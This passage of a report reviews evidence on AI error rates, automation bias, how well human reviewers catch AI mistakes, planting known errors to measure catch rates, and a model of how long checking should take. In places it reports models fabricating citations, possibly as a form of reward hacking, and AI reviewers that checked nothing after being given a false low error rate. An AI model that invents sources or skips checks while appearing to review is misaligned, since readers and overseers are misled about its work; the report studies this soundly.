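In a study for The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues instead checked references in biomedical papers individually, without subtracting a baseline. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that their system covered almost 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. It checked the 97.1 million references that had a standard identifier, such as a PubMed number. A reference counted as fabricated if its details did not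 match its identifier and no major database listed it.

Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper the team examined, 18 of the 30 references were fake, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

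This study is better evidence that particular references are false, but it does not show who or what invented them. The researchers list careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) as possible causes.

The two studies report very different numbers of false references. Topaz and colleagues, writing in the Lancet, found 4,046 in just over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PMC in August 2025. As a share of the references examined, Topaz's figure for late 2025 is about 0.013%, one-twentieth of Zhao's 0.27%. This is probably mainly because Topaz and colleagues could check only references with an identifier, which a paper that doesn't exist would usually lack. They also tested how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they missed.

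### People make mistakes too

Defenders of AI often argue that people also make mistakes and that hardly anyone counts them, and the evidence supports both points. Reviewers reported hallucinations in a fifth of the physicians' notes in the Suki study, lawyers lost 31% of the marks in the Vals AI test, and maintainers rejected a third of the human-written code in METR's study. Many people would have assumed before these studies that the professionals' work was close to perfect. A firm that expects perfection from AI may reject a tool that would have improved its work.

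The argument is weaker where nobody has measured people's error rates. If 9% of AI summaries of asylum interviews are faulty, caseworkers' own notes could be worse or much better. Fox and colleagues' census of scribes and Das and colleagues' test of legal systems also lack a human error rate for comparison.

AI also makes some mistakes that people rarely make. A researcher may get a date wrong or cite a paper without reading it carefully, but has little reason to invent a paper. The same number of errors could therefore do more harm if readers don't expect them and don't check for them.

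Human error rates also depend on working conditions. The lawyers in the Vals AI test had two weeks and no clients waiting. Clinicians did better than AI when they wrote notes for a study, but worse when the comparison used their everyday notes. An organisation that wants to know whether AI would improve its work needs to measure its staff's error rates under ordinary working conditions.

Comparing AI's error rate with people's requires a larger sample than measuring either rate alone. Suppose the contracts firm finds errors in six of 200 AI summaries and in ten of 200 that lawyers wrote unaided. The rates are 3% and 5%, a difference that would mean 200 fewer faulty summaries a year with AI. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.8 points in AI's favour to 1.8 points in the lawyers' favour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the firm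 would need about 1,500 summaries of each kind.

The firm also has to compare work at the same stage. If its lawyers' unaided summaries were wrong 2% of the time and went out unreviewed, 200 faulty ones would reach clients each year. The AI's drafts are wrong more often, at 3%, but a review that caught 60% of the faulty ones would leave 120. The medical comparisons tested drafts. Taylor Anderson, a doctor who has studied AI scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there is no current research on the notes that go into patients' records after a clinician edits them.

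### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The next table lists the main results. It is not a ranking, because the studies counted different things and some reviewers were stricter than others.

| Work | What the rate is a share of | What counted as an error | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research, four products | Marks on 200 questions | Marks lost for accuracy, sources or presentation | 22% to 26% | 31% |
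| Answers on data protection law, best of eight systems | 149 answers | At least one claim without support | 20.1% | Not measured |
| Clinical notes, Suki's scribe | Two reviews each of 97 notes | Reviewer reported a hallucination | 31% | 20% |
| Clinical notes, census of three scribes | 565 notes | Strict AI reviewers upheld an error | 31.3% | Not measured |
| Clinical notes in everyday use | 356 notes | Physician reported an accidental omission | 18% | Not measured |
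| Asylum interview summaries | Summaries, number not published | Specialist found it inaccurate or incomplete | 9% | Not measured |
| References in PMC, August 2025 | References | No matching title, beyond the pre-AI rate | 0.27% | Subtracted as the baseline |

AI's measured error rate was three times as high for clinical notes as for summaries of asylum interviews, but the difference may partly reflect how reviewers searched for errors. The census searched each note twelve times, and the Home Office doesn't describe how its specialists searched. The two 31% figures for clinical notes match only by coincidence, since one came from clinicians ticking a box and the other from AI reviewers told to reject doubtful errors.

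Fox and colleagues describe a study in which, as in the census, the measured error rate depended heavily on the reviewer. A scribe vendor had its notes on 385 consultations checked in two ways. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, and clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%.

Measured error rates depend as much on how a study counts errors as on who reviews the work. Omissions made up 23% of all errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in the other audits of AI notes that Fox and colleagues compared with their own. But the census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that physicians reported in everyday use.

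### Do newer models make fewer errors?

Newer models are more reliable on some tasks, but a firm can't assume that an upgrade will reduce errors in its own work. The clearest evidence comes from tests that ask models for references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for academic references in four fields and checked the 69,557 they gave against three databases. He cites an earlier study by Walters and Wilder that compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The table combines these results with those of Das and colleagues.

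| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 55% | 18% |
| References without a close match, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini | 45.3% | 11.4% |
| The same, with a looser match | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| References without a close match, Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| The same, with a looser match | 19.2% | 22.8% |
| Faulty answers on data protection, GPT-4 and GPT-5 with keyword search | 30.9% | 20.1% |
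| The same, with the other search method | 20.1% | 36.2% |

OpenAI's small model improved and Anthropic's got slightly worse. The looser test is probably the better guide to how many references were invented. Naser had another AI check 75 references that passed only the looser test, and it confirmed that 71 were real. By the looser test, OpenAI's improvement is still large, but much smaller than the fourfold drop measured by the stricter test.

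The effect of a new model depends on the search system used with it. In the legal test, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 with one search method and worse with the other, on both sets of laws. Where it did worse, GPT-5 also wrote longer answers than GPT-4, but length can't fully explain the result because its error rate per claim was higher too.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 gave false citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, which shows that a model can improve in general and still get worse at one task. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures do not describe today's best tools.

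Models may fabricate citations because developers train them to give answers that people like, and people like answers with sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared language models before and after this training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, and asking for citations made the trained models fabricate much more. Naboulsi considers the explanation possible but unproven, because the trained models may have been following the instruction to provide sources. He also tested only openly available models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

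Even when models make mistakes less often, the total number of mistakes can grow because more people use AI for more work. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the rise in false references was levelling off, although models had improved and many could now search the web.

A simple check can reduce errors more than a new model does. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten AI tools. Between 3% and 13% of each tool's addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The researchers then gave three models a short program that tests links and let them correct their own answers.

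| Model | Dead links without the program | Dead links with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked it. Most of the unclassified links that the researchers later opened in a real browser either worked or were merely blocked. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, had the same program, but 7.5% of its links were still dead because it kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged.

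## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Organisations often respond to worries about AI errors by promising that a professional will check everything before it goes out, as the UK government did with its asylum tool. This reduces errors only if reviewers do the checks and find the mistakes. Measured catch rates range from about 20% to almost 90%, depending on the task, the reviewer's experience and how visible the errors are.

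### How many people check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. A quarter compared the output with other sources. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the tool, and others thought checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time.

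About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, warn that this habit fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot.

Many of these people used AI for fun or for unimportant tasks, but workers give similar answers. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed more than 1,000 employed Americans for a report published in April 2026, and 35% said they reviewed AI output rarely or only occasionally before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026). Seniority may not help, since *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports on an October survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over themselves.

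These surveys measure what people say they do, and someone who glances at a draft can honestly claim to have reviewed it. Skipped reviews lower the catch rate. If the contracts firm's reviewers read only 80% of the faulty summaries and catch 70% of those they read, the firm catches 56% overall.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not point out. A lawyer checking an AI summary of a lease might therefore accept an invented renewal option, or fail to notice that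 the summary leaves out the cap on liability.

Dratsch and colleagues measured the first kind of mistake in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

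| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate, because a radiologist who gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion had in effect caught the error. The most experienced group's rate was more than double that of the least experienced, but they still missed over half of the errors. The suggestions were simulated and consisted of a category, not text, so these percentages do not apply to reviewers of AI-written documents.

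*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

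The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group with flawed recommendations and 90.5% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, and all six cases were equally hard, the physicians with flawed recommendations got about 62% of those three right. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

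Everyone in the trial used AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals that includes this comparison. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

#### Evidence that experts do better

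Some of the research on automation bias exaggerates the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did their own kind of work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This suggests that many participants had no reason to review the AI's advice properly. The mammogram experiment is an exception, since its participants were radiologists, who rate mammograms for a living.

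In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations, and that their assessments contained fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

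The highest catch rate comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a catch rate of about 88%. Errors that common keep a reviewer alert, and a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense. Generative tools usually make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes usually read more fluently.

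### The consultants who used GPT-4

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on professionals who use generative AI. It tested consultants using GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that on tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it were 25% faster and did better work. The researchers also chose one task in advance that looked like ordinary consulting, because GPT-4 handled it badly.

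| Consultants | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

On average, consultants in the two groups with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. The group that received an overview of prompting was the fastest and the least accurate.

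The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much. But Lijo points out that someone who judged its reliability correctly might also have checked very little, because a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences. The published data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and consultants might check more carefully at a firm whose clients can sue it.

The 19-point gap comes from one older model on one task chosen so that the model would get it wrong. Current models are far more capable and might well get the same task right. They still fail at other tasks, which may again look like ordinary work to the person using them.

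Lijo also tested an AI reviewer in place of a person, to separate failing to check a figure from failing to correct an error after checking. The reviewer could look up figures in company filings to check a short financial brief. When Lijo told it that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although the true figure was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate, it always checked, and no errors remained. It corrected every error its lookups exposed, so it missed errors only when it had not looked up the relevant line. People may behave differently, but the contracts firm could find out by logging whether its reviewers open the contract.

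### What else lowers the catch rate

Fluent writing probably makes reviewers less suspicious, but the evidence is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who received fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but had learned the least. A reviewer who reads a polished summary first could feel familiar with a contract without having read it closely.

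There is better evidence that effort affects whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Software that lets a reviewer approve a summary with one click but requires a form to reject it creates the same incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

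#### Time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the important 25% threshold. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Wrong switches occurred in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

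That 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors got past the experts. If the AI had been wrong in 100 assessments, for example, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 38% of those. The researchers also had too little data left for their planned statistical tests, so the effect of time pressure is uncertain.

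#### Not knowing when to stop

Someone who writes a summary can tell when it is finished, but a reviewer who has found two errors does not know whether there is a third. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, makes this point in an article that Wilkins (2026) discusses in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*. She writes that a worker must choose what to check without knowing "whether an error exists, where it might be or what form it might take".

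Reviewers may well stop too early to find omissions. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, but in the scribe audit a clinician needed almost 14 minutes to confirm a single omission. The consultants in the GPT-4 experiment saved time and did better work on the tasks that suited the model, so Wilkins goes too far in concluding from the burden of checking that AI is more trouble than it is worth.

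#### Rare errors

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Lijo cites a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues as evidence. That study tested visual search, the kind of work baggage screeners do, so the size of the effect in reading contracts or medical notes is unknown.

Errors at the contracts firm are rare enough to create the conditions for the low-prevalence effect. Reviewing a summary takes 15 minutes, so if 3% of drafts contain errors, a reviewer reads for more than eight hours, on average, for each faulty summary. At 2%, it takes twelve and a half hours. Error rates were much higher in the experiments on doctors, where the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms and for half of the cases in the ChatGPT trial. If the low-prevalence effect applies to documents, reviewers in ordinary work could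 miss a larger share of errors than the participants in those experiments did.

### When a better tool changes nothing

The 60% catch rate used so far for the firm was invented. Suppose the firm measures the rate and finds 70%. A 3% draft error rate produces 300 faulty summaries, of which reviewers catch 210 and clients receive 90. The firm then switches to a model that gets only 2% of summaries wrong.

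| | Old model | Better model, equally careful reviewers | Better model, relaxed reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Faulty drafts | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Faulty drafts that reviewers catch | 210 | 140 | 110 |
| Faulty summaries that reach clients | 90 | 60 | 90 |

If the catch rate falls to 55%, the firm has paid for a better model but its clients see no improvement. Below 55%, they are worse off than before. The firm's records would still appear to show an improvement, because reviewers would report fewer errors (110 instead of 210 at a 55% catch rate).

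These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that reviewers relax by exactly this much. But some people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues stopped checking as their trust grew, and in Lijo's model of optimal checking, even a perfectly rational reviewer checks less as a tool improves. A catch rate measured with one AI model may therefore be wrong for the next, even with the same reviewers.

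### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

The firm can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by adding summaries with known errors to the review queue and counting how many they find. Planting 200 errors tests the reviewers 200 times, whereas rereading 200 summaries they have passed would turn up only about two missed errors, because fewer than 1% of those summaries are faulty.

The procedure has four steps.

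1. Someone outside the review team copies a summary that an audit has found to be sound and introduces one material error into the copy.
2. The copy goes into the queue, looking like any other summary. The sound original stays in a separate file.
3. The firm records whether the reviewer found that particular error and corrected it properly. Flagging something else in the same summary does not count.
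4. The firm withdraws the copy, whether or not the reviewer caught the error, and sends the client the original.

The next table shows how precise the result is if reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors. The last column assumes that the draft error rate is exactly 3%.

| Errors planted | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Faulty summaries reaching clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% | 57 to 131 |
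| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 66 to 119 |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% | 72 to 110 |

The firm would need to plant about 160 errors before a change of model and another 160 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that the share its reviewers catch had fallen from 70% to 55%.

Planted errors also provide a second estimate of the draft error rate:

faulty drafts = real faulty drafts found ÷ share of planted errors found.

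If reviewers found 210 real faulty summaries in a year and 70% of the planted ones, there were about 210/0.7 = 300 real faulty summaries. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch only half of the real ones, there were 420, and 210 of them reached clients instead of 90.

#### Choosing which errors to plant

The catch rate depends heavily on the kind of error. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of planted figures that belonged to another company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds, which included transposed digits and figures from the wrong period. A firm that planted mostly obvious errors would therefore get a misleadingly high catch rate. Firms should instead copy the mistakes that their own audits have found, in roughly the same proportions, and report a separate catch rate for costly errors.

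In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information, so omissions need particular care. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored 100 out of 100. The contracts firm can avoid this problem by also counting how often its reviewers flag summaries that an audit has found to be sound.

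#### Precautions

The greatest danger is that a planted error reaches a client or patient. The firm needs a register of every altered copy, and its software should block those copies from being sent out. Hospitals should never plant errors in live records, because another clinician could act on an error before anyone withdraws it. The ChatGPT trial avoided this risk by using fictitious patients.

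Managers should tell reviewers that the queue will contain planted errors, without saying which summaries or when. Secret tests would damage trust once discovered, and reviewers who fear punishment may focus on spotting the tests. The firm should therefore publish only team results and keep individual results out of appraisals. Reviewers who know about the tests will probably read more carefully, so the measured rate applies only while the testing continues.

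The firm should also spread the planted errors over the whole year. If it put all 200 into one month, more than a fifth of that month's summaries would be faulty, and reviewers would soon expect errors. Spread over a year, the planted errors would raise the share of faulty summaries only from 3% to about 5%. Reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so even that increase could make the catch rate look slightly better than it is.

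### What helps reviewers

Linking each statement in a summary to the clause behind it should help, because it makes checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made verifying the AI's output easier than doing the task alone. That fits the experiment in which people corrected fewer errors when corrections took more effort. But reviewers have to open the links, and a real source may not support the statement attached to it, as happened in KPMG's report. Links also don't help reviewers find omissions.

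Explanations that only give the AI's reasons are less reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and neither additional step-by-step reasoning nor further analysis restored it.

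Reviewers also rely less on an AI when they have to decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* cites. The experts who estimated tumour cells worked in this order and seldom abandoned a correct answer, but their experiment does not show that the order was the reason. The contracts firm's reviewers could list the key facts in a lease before opening the summary, as the firm's auditors do. This would probably take longer than 15 minutes, so the firm might reserve it for complex contracts.

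A standard checklist of required facts would take less time and is a promising way to catch omissions. The best evidence for it comes from AI checkers, which found far more omissions when they had a list. Reviewers might tick the boxes without looking, so the firm should ask them to enter the clause number for each item, then test the list with planted omissions.

There is less evidence that training helps reviewers catch errors. The physicians misled by ChatGPT had all completed a 20-hour training course, and the consultants who received an overview of prompting did worse than those who received none. Neither result proves that training is useless, because the physicians' trial had no untrained group and an overview of prompting teaches people to use a tool rather than check its output.

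General warnings seem unlikely to help much either. Most respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues already knew that AI makes mistakes. They responded poorly to reminders but liked direct instructions to verify results, and some wanted more detail on how to do so. The survey measured preferences, not catch rates. In Lijo's experiment, an instruction to treat the drafter's stated record as unverified made little difference, even for an AI reviewer. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

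The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Reviewers who hear only an average, such as that 97% of summaries are sound, may check less carefully. The firm could instead give its reviewers separate error rates for complex and routine contracts, along with examples of the clauses the AI most often gets wrong.

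## How much checking does a known error rate call for?

How long reviewers should spend on each output depends on the draft error rate, how quickly they find errors, and how much harm a missed error does. Suppose the contracts firm's reviewers need five minutes on average to find an error, and a missed error takes ten hours to fix. At a draft error rate of 3%, they should spend about six minutes on each summary. If a missed error took only one hour to fix, checking would not be worth their time.

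Both answers follow from a model in Lijo's paper *Counting the Bandages*, which also reports his experiment with AI reviewers. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

### The break-even cost of an error

Lijo starts with two quantities that a firm can measure without any model. Time saved is the difference between how long a task takes with AI and without it, including the time spent on prompts and checking. Extra escaped errors are the difference between the two escaped error rates, which auditors measure without knowing how anyone produced the work. Together they give a break-even cost:

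break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task.

If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it breaks even when each extra error takes up 18/0.03, or 600, minutes of somebody's time. It saves time overall only if an escaped error takes up less than those ten hours. A tool that makes work slower but more accurate saves time overall only if an error takes up more than the break-even figure.

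The contracts firm can use the same calculation to decide whether to keep its review. Reviewers spend 15 minutes on each summary and catch 70% of the 300 faulty ones. Without the review, the firm would save 2,500 hours a year but send out 210 more faulty summaries, so dropping it would save time overall only if a faulty summary takes less than about 12 hours to sort out.

Lijo puts the break-even point at about 48 minutes for the consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly, a trade few clients would accept.

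Checking also limits how much time a faster model can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. If an expert reviews every output, the work can be at most 3.7 times as fast, even if the AI writes instantly. OpenAI's announcement said models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counted only the model's time.

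### When checking stops paying

To work out how long to check, Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it. (This κ is unrelated to Cohen's kappa.) The chance of finding the error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ).

With κ = 5, reviewers find 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so they find fewer errors in each minute than in the one before.

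An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it escapes, so finding it saves c − R. If a share q of drafts contain an error, then after V minutes of checking, one more minute saves on average

q × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ) ÷ κ minutes.

The reviewer should continue for as long as this is more than the minute it takes. At the very start, when V is zero, it is less than one minute if q is below

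q† = κ ÷ (c − R).

Below this threshold, checking costs more than it saves. Above it, the value of another minute falls to exactly one minute after

V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. The firm's 3% error rate then calls for 6.3 minutes a summary. Its audit of 200 summaries left a range of 1.4% to 6.4%, which calls for anything from about 2.5 to 10 minutes.

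The result depends heavily on the cost of an escaped error, which most firms know less precisely than their error rate.

| Cost of an escaped error | Threshold | Best checking time at 3% | Faulty summaries that reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | None | 300 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 6.3 minutes | 85 |
| 100 hours | 0.08% | 17.9 minutes | 8 |

A firm that knows which kinds of summary have more errors can do better by spending longer checking those. In the earlier stratified audit, 12% of complex summaries and 2% of routine ones were faulty. If each escaped error loses the firm ten hours, the best checking times are about 13 minutes for a complex summary and 4 for a routine one. This saves about 190 hours a year compared with checking every summary for 6.3 minutes. Either way, 85 errors escape, but the number in complex contracts falls from 34 to about 8.

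### Why a better model saves time but not errors

In Lijo's model, a reviewer stops checking when the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error has fallen to q†. A draft from a better AI starts closer to q†, so the reviewer stops sooner, but the chance of an undiscovered error at that point is the same.

| Draft error rate | Best checking time | Checking hours a year | Catch rate | Faulty summaries that reach clients |
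|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 2,057 | 92% | 85 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 1,053 | 72% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 716 | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 138 | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | None | 0 | 0% | 50 |

Clients see an improvement only once the draft error rate falls below 0.85%. By the rule of three, the firm would need to make about 350 checks without finding an error to show that the rate was below that level.

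The rows for 3% and 2% closely resemble the earlier example in which reviewers relaxed after an upgrade and their catch rate fell from 70% to 55%. Relaxing is the policy that takes the fewest hours overall here, although it looked like carelessness in that example. If reviewers still spent 6.3 minutes on each summary after the upgrade to 2%, only about 56 faulty summaries would reach clients. But the firm would spend an extra 338 hours to prevent 28 errors, or 12 hours per error, when each error would have taken up only ten hours.

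Making errors easier to find reduces both total cost and the number of errors that escape checking. If links to the relevant clauses halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time would fall to 4.9 minutes and the number of faulty summaries reaching clients would fall to 42. Better displays do not always have this effect, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

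### The cost of over-trust

Suppose the firm's reviewers believe that 1% of summaries are faulty when the true rate is 3%. They spend 0.8 minutes on each summary instead of 6.3, and the firm records a saving of about 940 hours a year. But 254 faulty summaries reach clients instead of 85, and the extra 169 take about 1,690 hours to correct, so the firm loses 750 hours overall.

If people underestimate the error rate by a factor of m but still do some checking, the net loss per output is

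κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes.

When κ = 5 and reviewers underestimate the error rate tenfold, they appear to save 12 minutes a task but lose 33.5 minutes once the escaped errors are included. If they overestimate the rate tenfold, they lose only 7 minutes. The next table applies the formula to the range from the firm's audit.

| Rate the firm plans for | Loss per summary if the true rate is 1.4% | If it is 3% | If it is 6.4% |
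|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0 | 1.9 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| 3% | 1.1 minutes | 0 | 1.9 minutes |
| 6.4% | 3.7 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 0 |

Planning for a 3% error rate loses at most about two minutes per summary, wherever the true rate falls in the range, so an audit of 200 summaries is precise enough for this decision. Planning for the lowest rate in the range could lose five times as much time.

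#### AI reviewers with a false error rate

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on AI reviewers, so his results are not direct evidence about people. Each reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a brief containing nine figures from company filings and could look up one line of a filing at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures thus counted as 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

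When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, they checked more as it rose, but more abruptly than his formula predicts. In 96% of reviews they looked up either every figure or none. At a 2% error rate, three-quarters checked nothing. At 5%, just over half checked everything, and at 10% and above, all of them did.

The break-even rate explains why most reviewers looked up nothing when Lijo told them that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%. With the false rate, reviewers spent about 21 fewer minutes checking each brief, but they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they were told the true rate. An average of 135 minutes per brief was lost to these errors.

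This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can check far too little when its instructions give the wrong error rate. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the model, because the instructions also gave the reviewers the costs, so they could just do the arithmetic. The experiment also did not properly test the claim that better models do not reduce escaped errors, because the reviewers checked every figure and missed nothing at error rates of 10% and above, and the batches at 2% and 5% contained only one faulty draft in total.

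Checking can also be a waste. Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the drafts, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so Lijo had to plant the errors. Reviewers who didn't know its record looked up every figure in 20 unaltered briefs and corrected none. Having Haiku write the briefs and Sonnet review them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone, and took 3.2 times as long. The 140 clean briefs put Haiku's error rate below about 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile.

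### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a draft contains at most one material error. A reviewer with κ = 5 who spends 6.3 minutes on a summary with three errors has a 72% chance of finding any given error but only a 37% chance of finding all three. When errors cluster, reviewers who follow the formula will stop too soon on the worst drafts.

It also assumes that reviewers would eventually find every error. With κ = 5, a 15-minute review should catch 95% of errors, but the firm's reviewers catch only 70%. They may search more slowly than the example assumes, or some errors may be impossible to find by rereading. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives a very similar rule that allows for undetectable errors. The table compares the two explanations with the original example.

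| Assumption | Threshold | Best checking time at 3% | Faulty summaries that reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 5, reviewers can find every error | 0.85% | 6.3 minutes | 85 |
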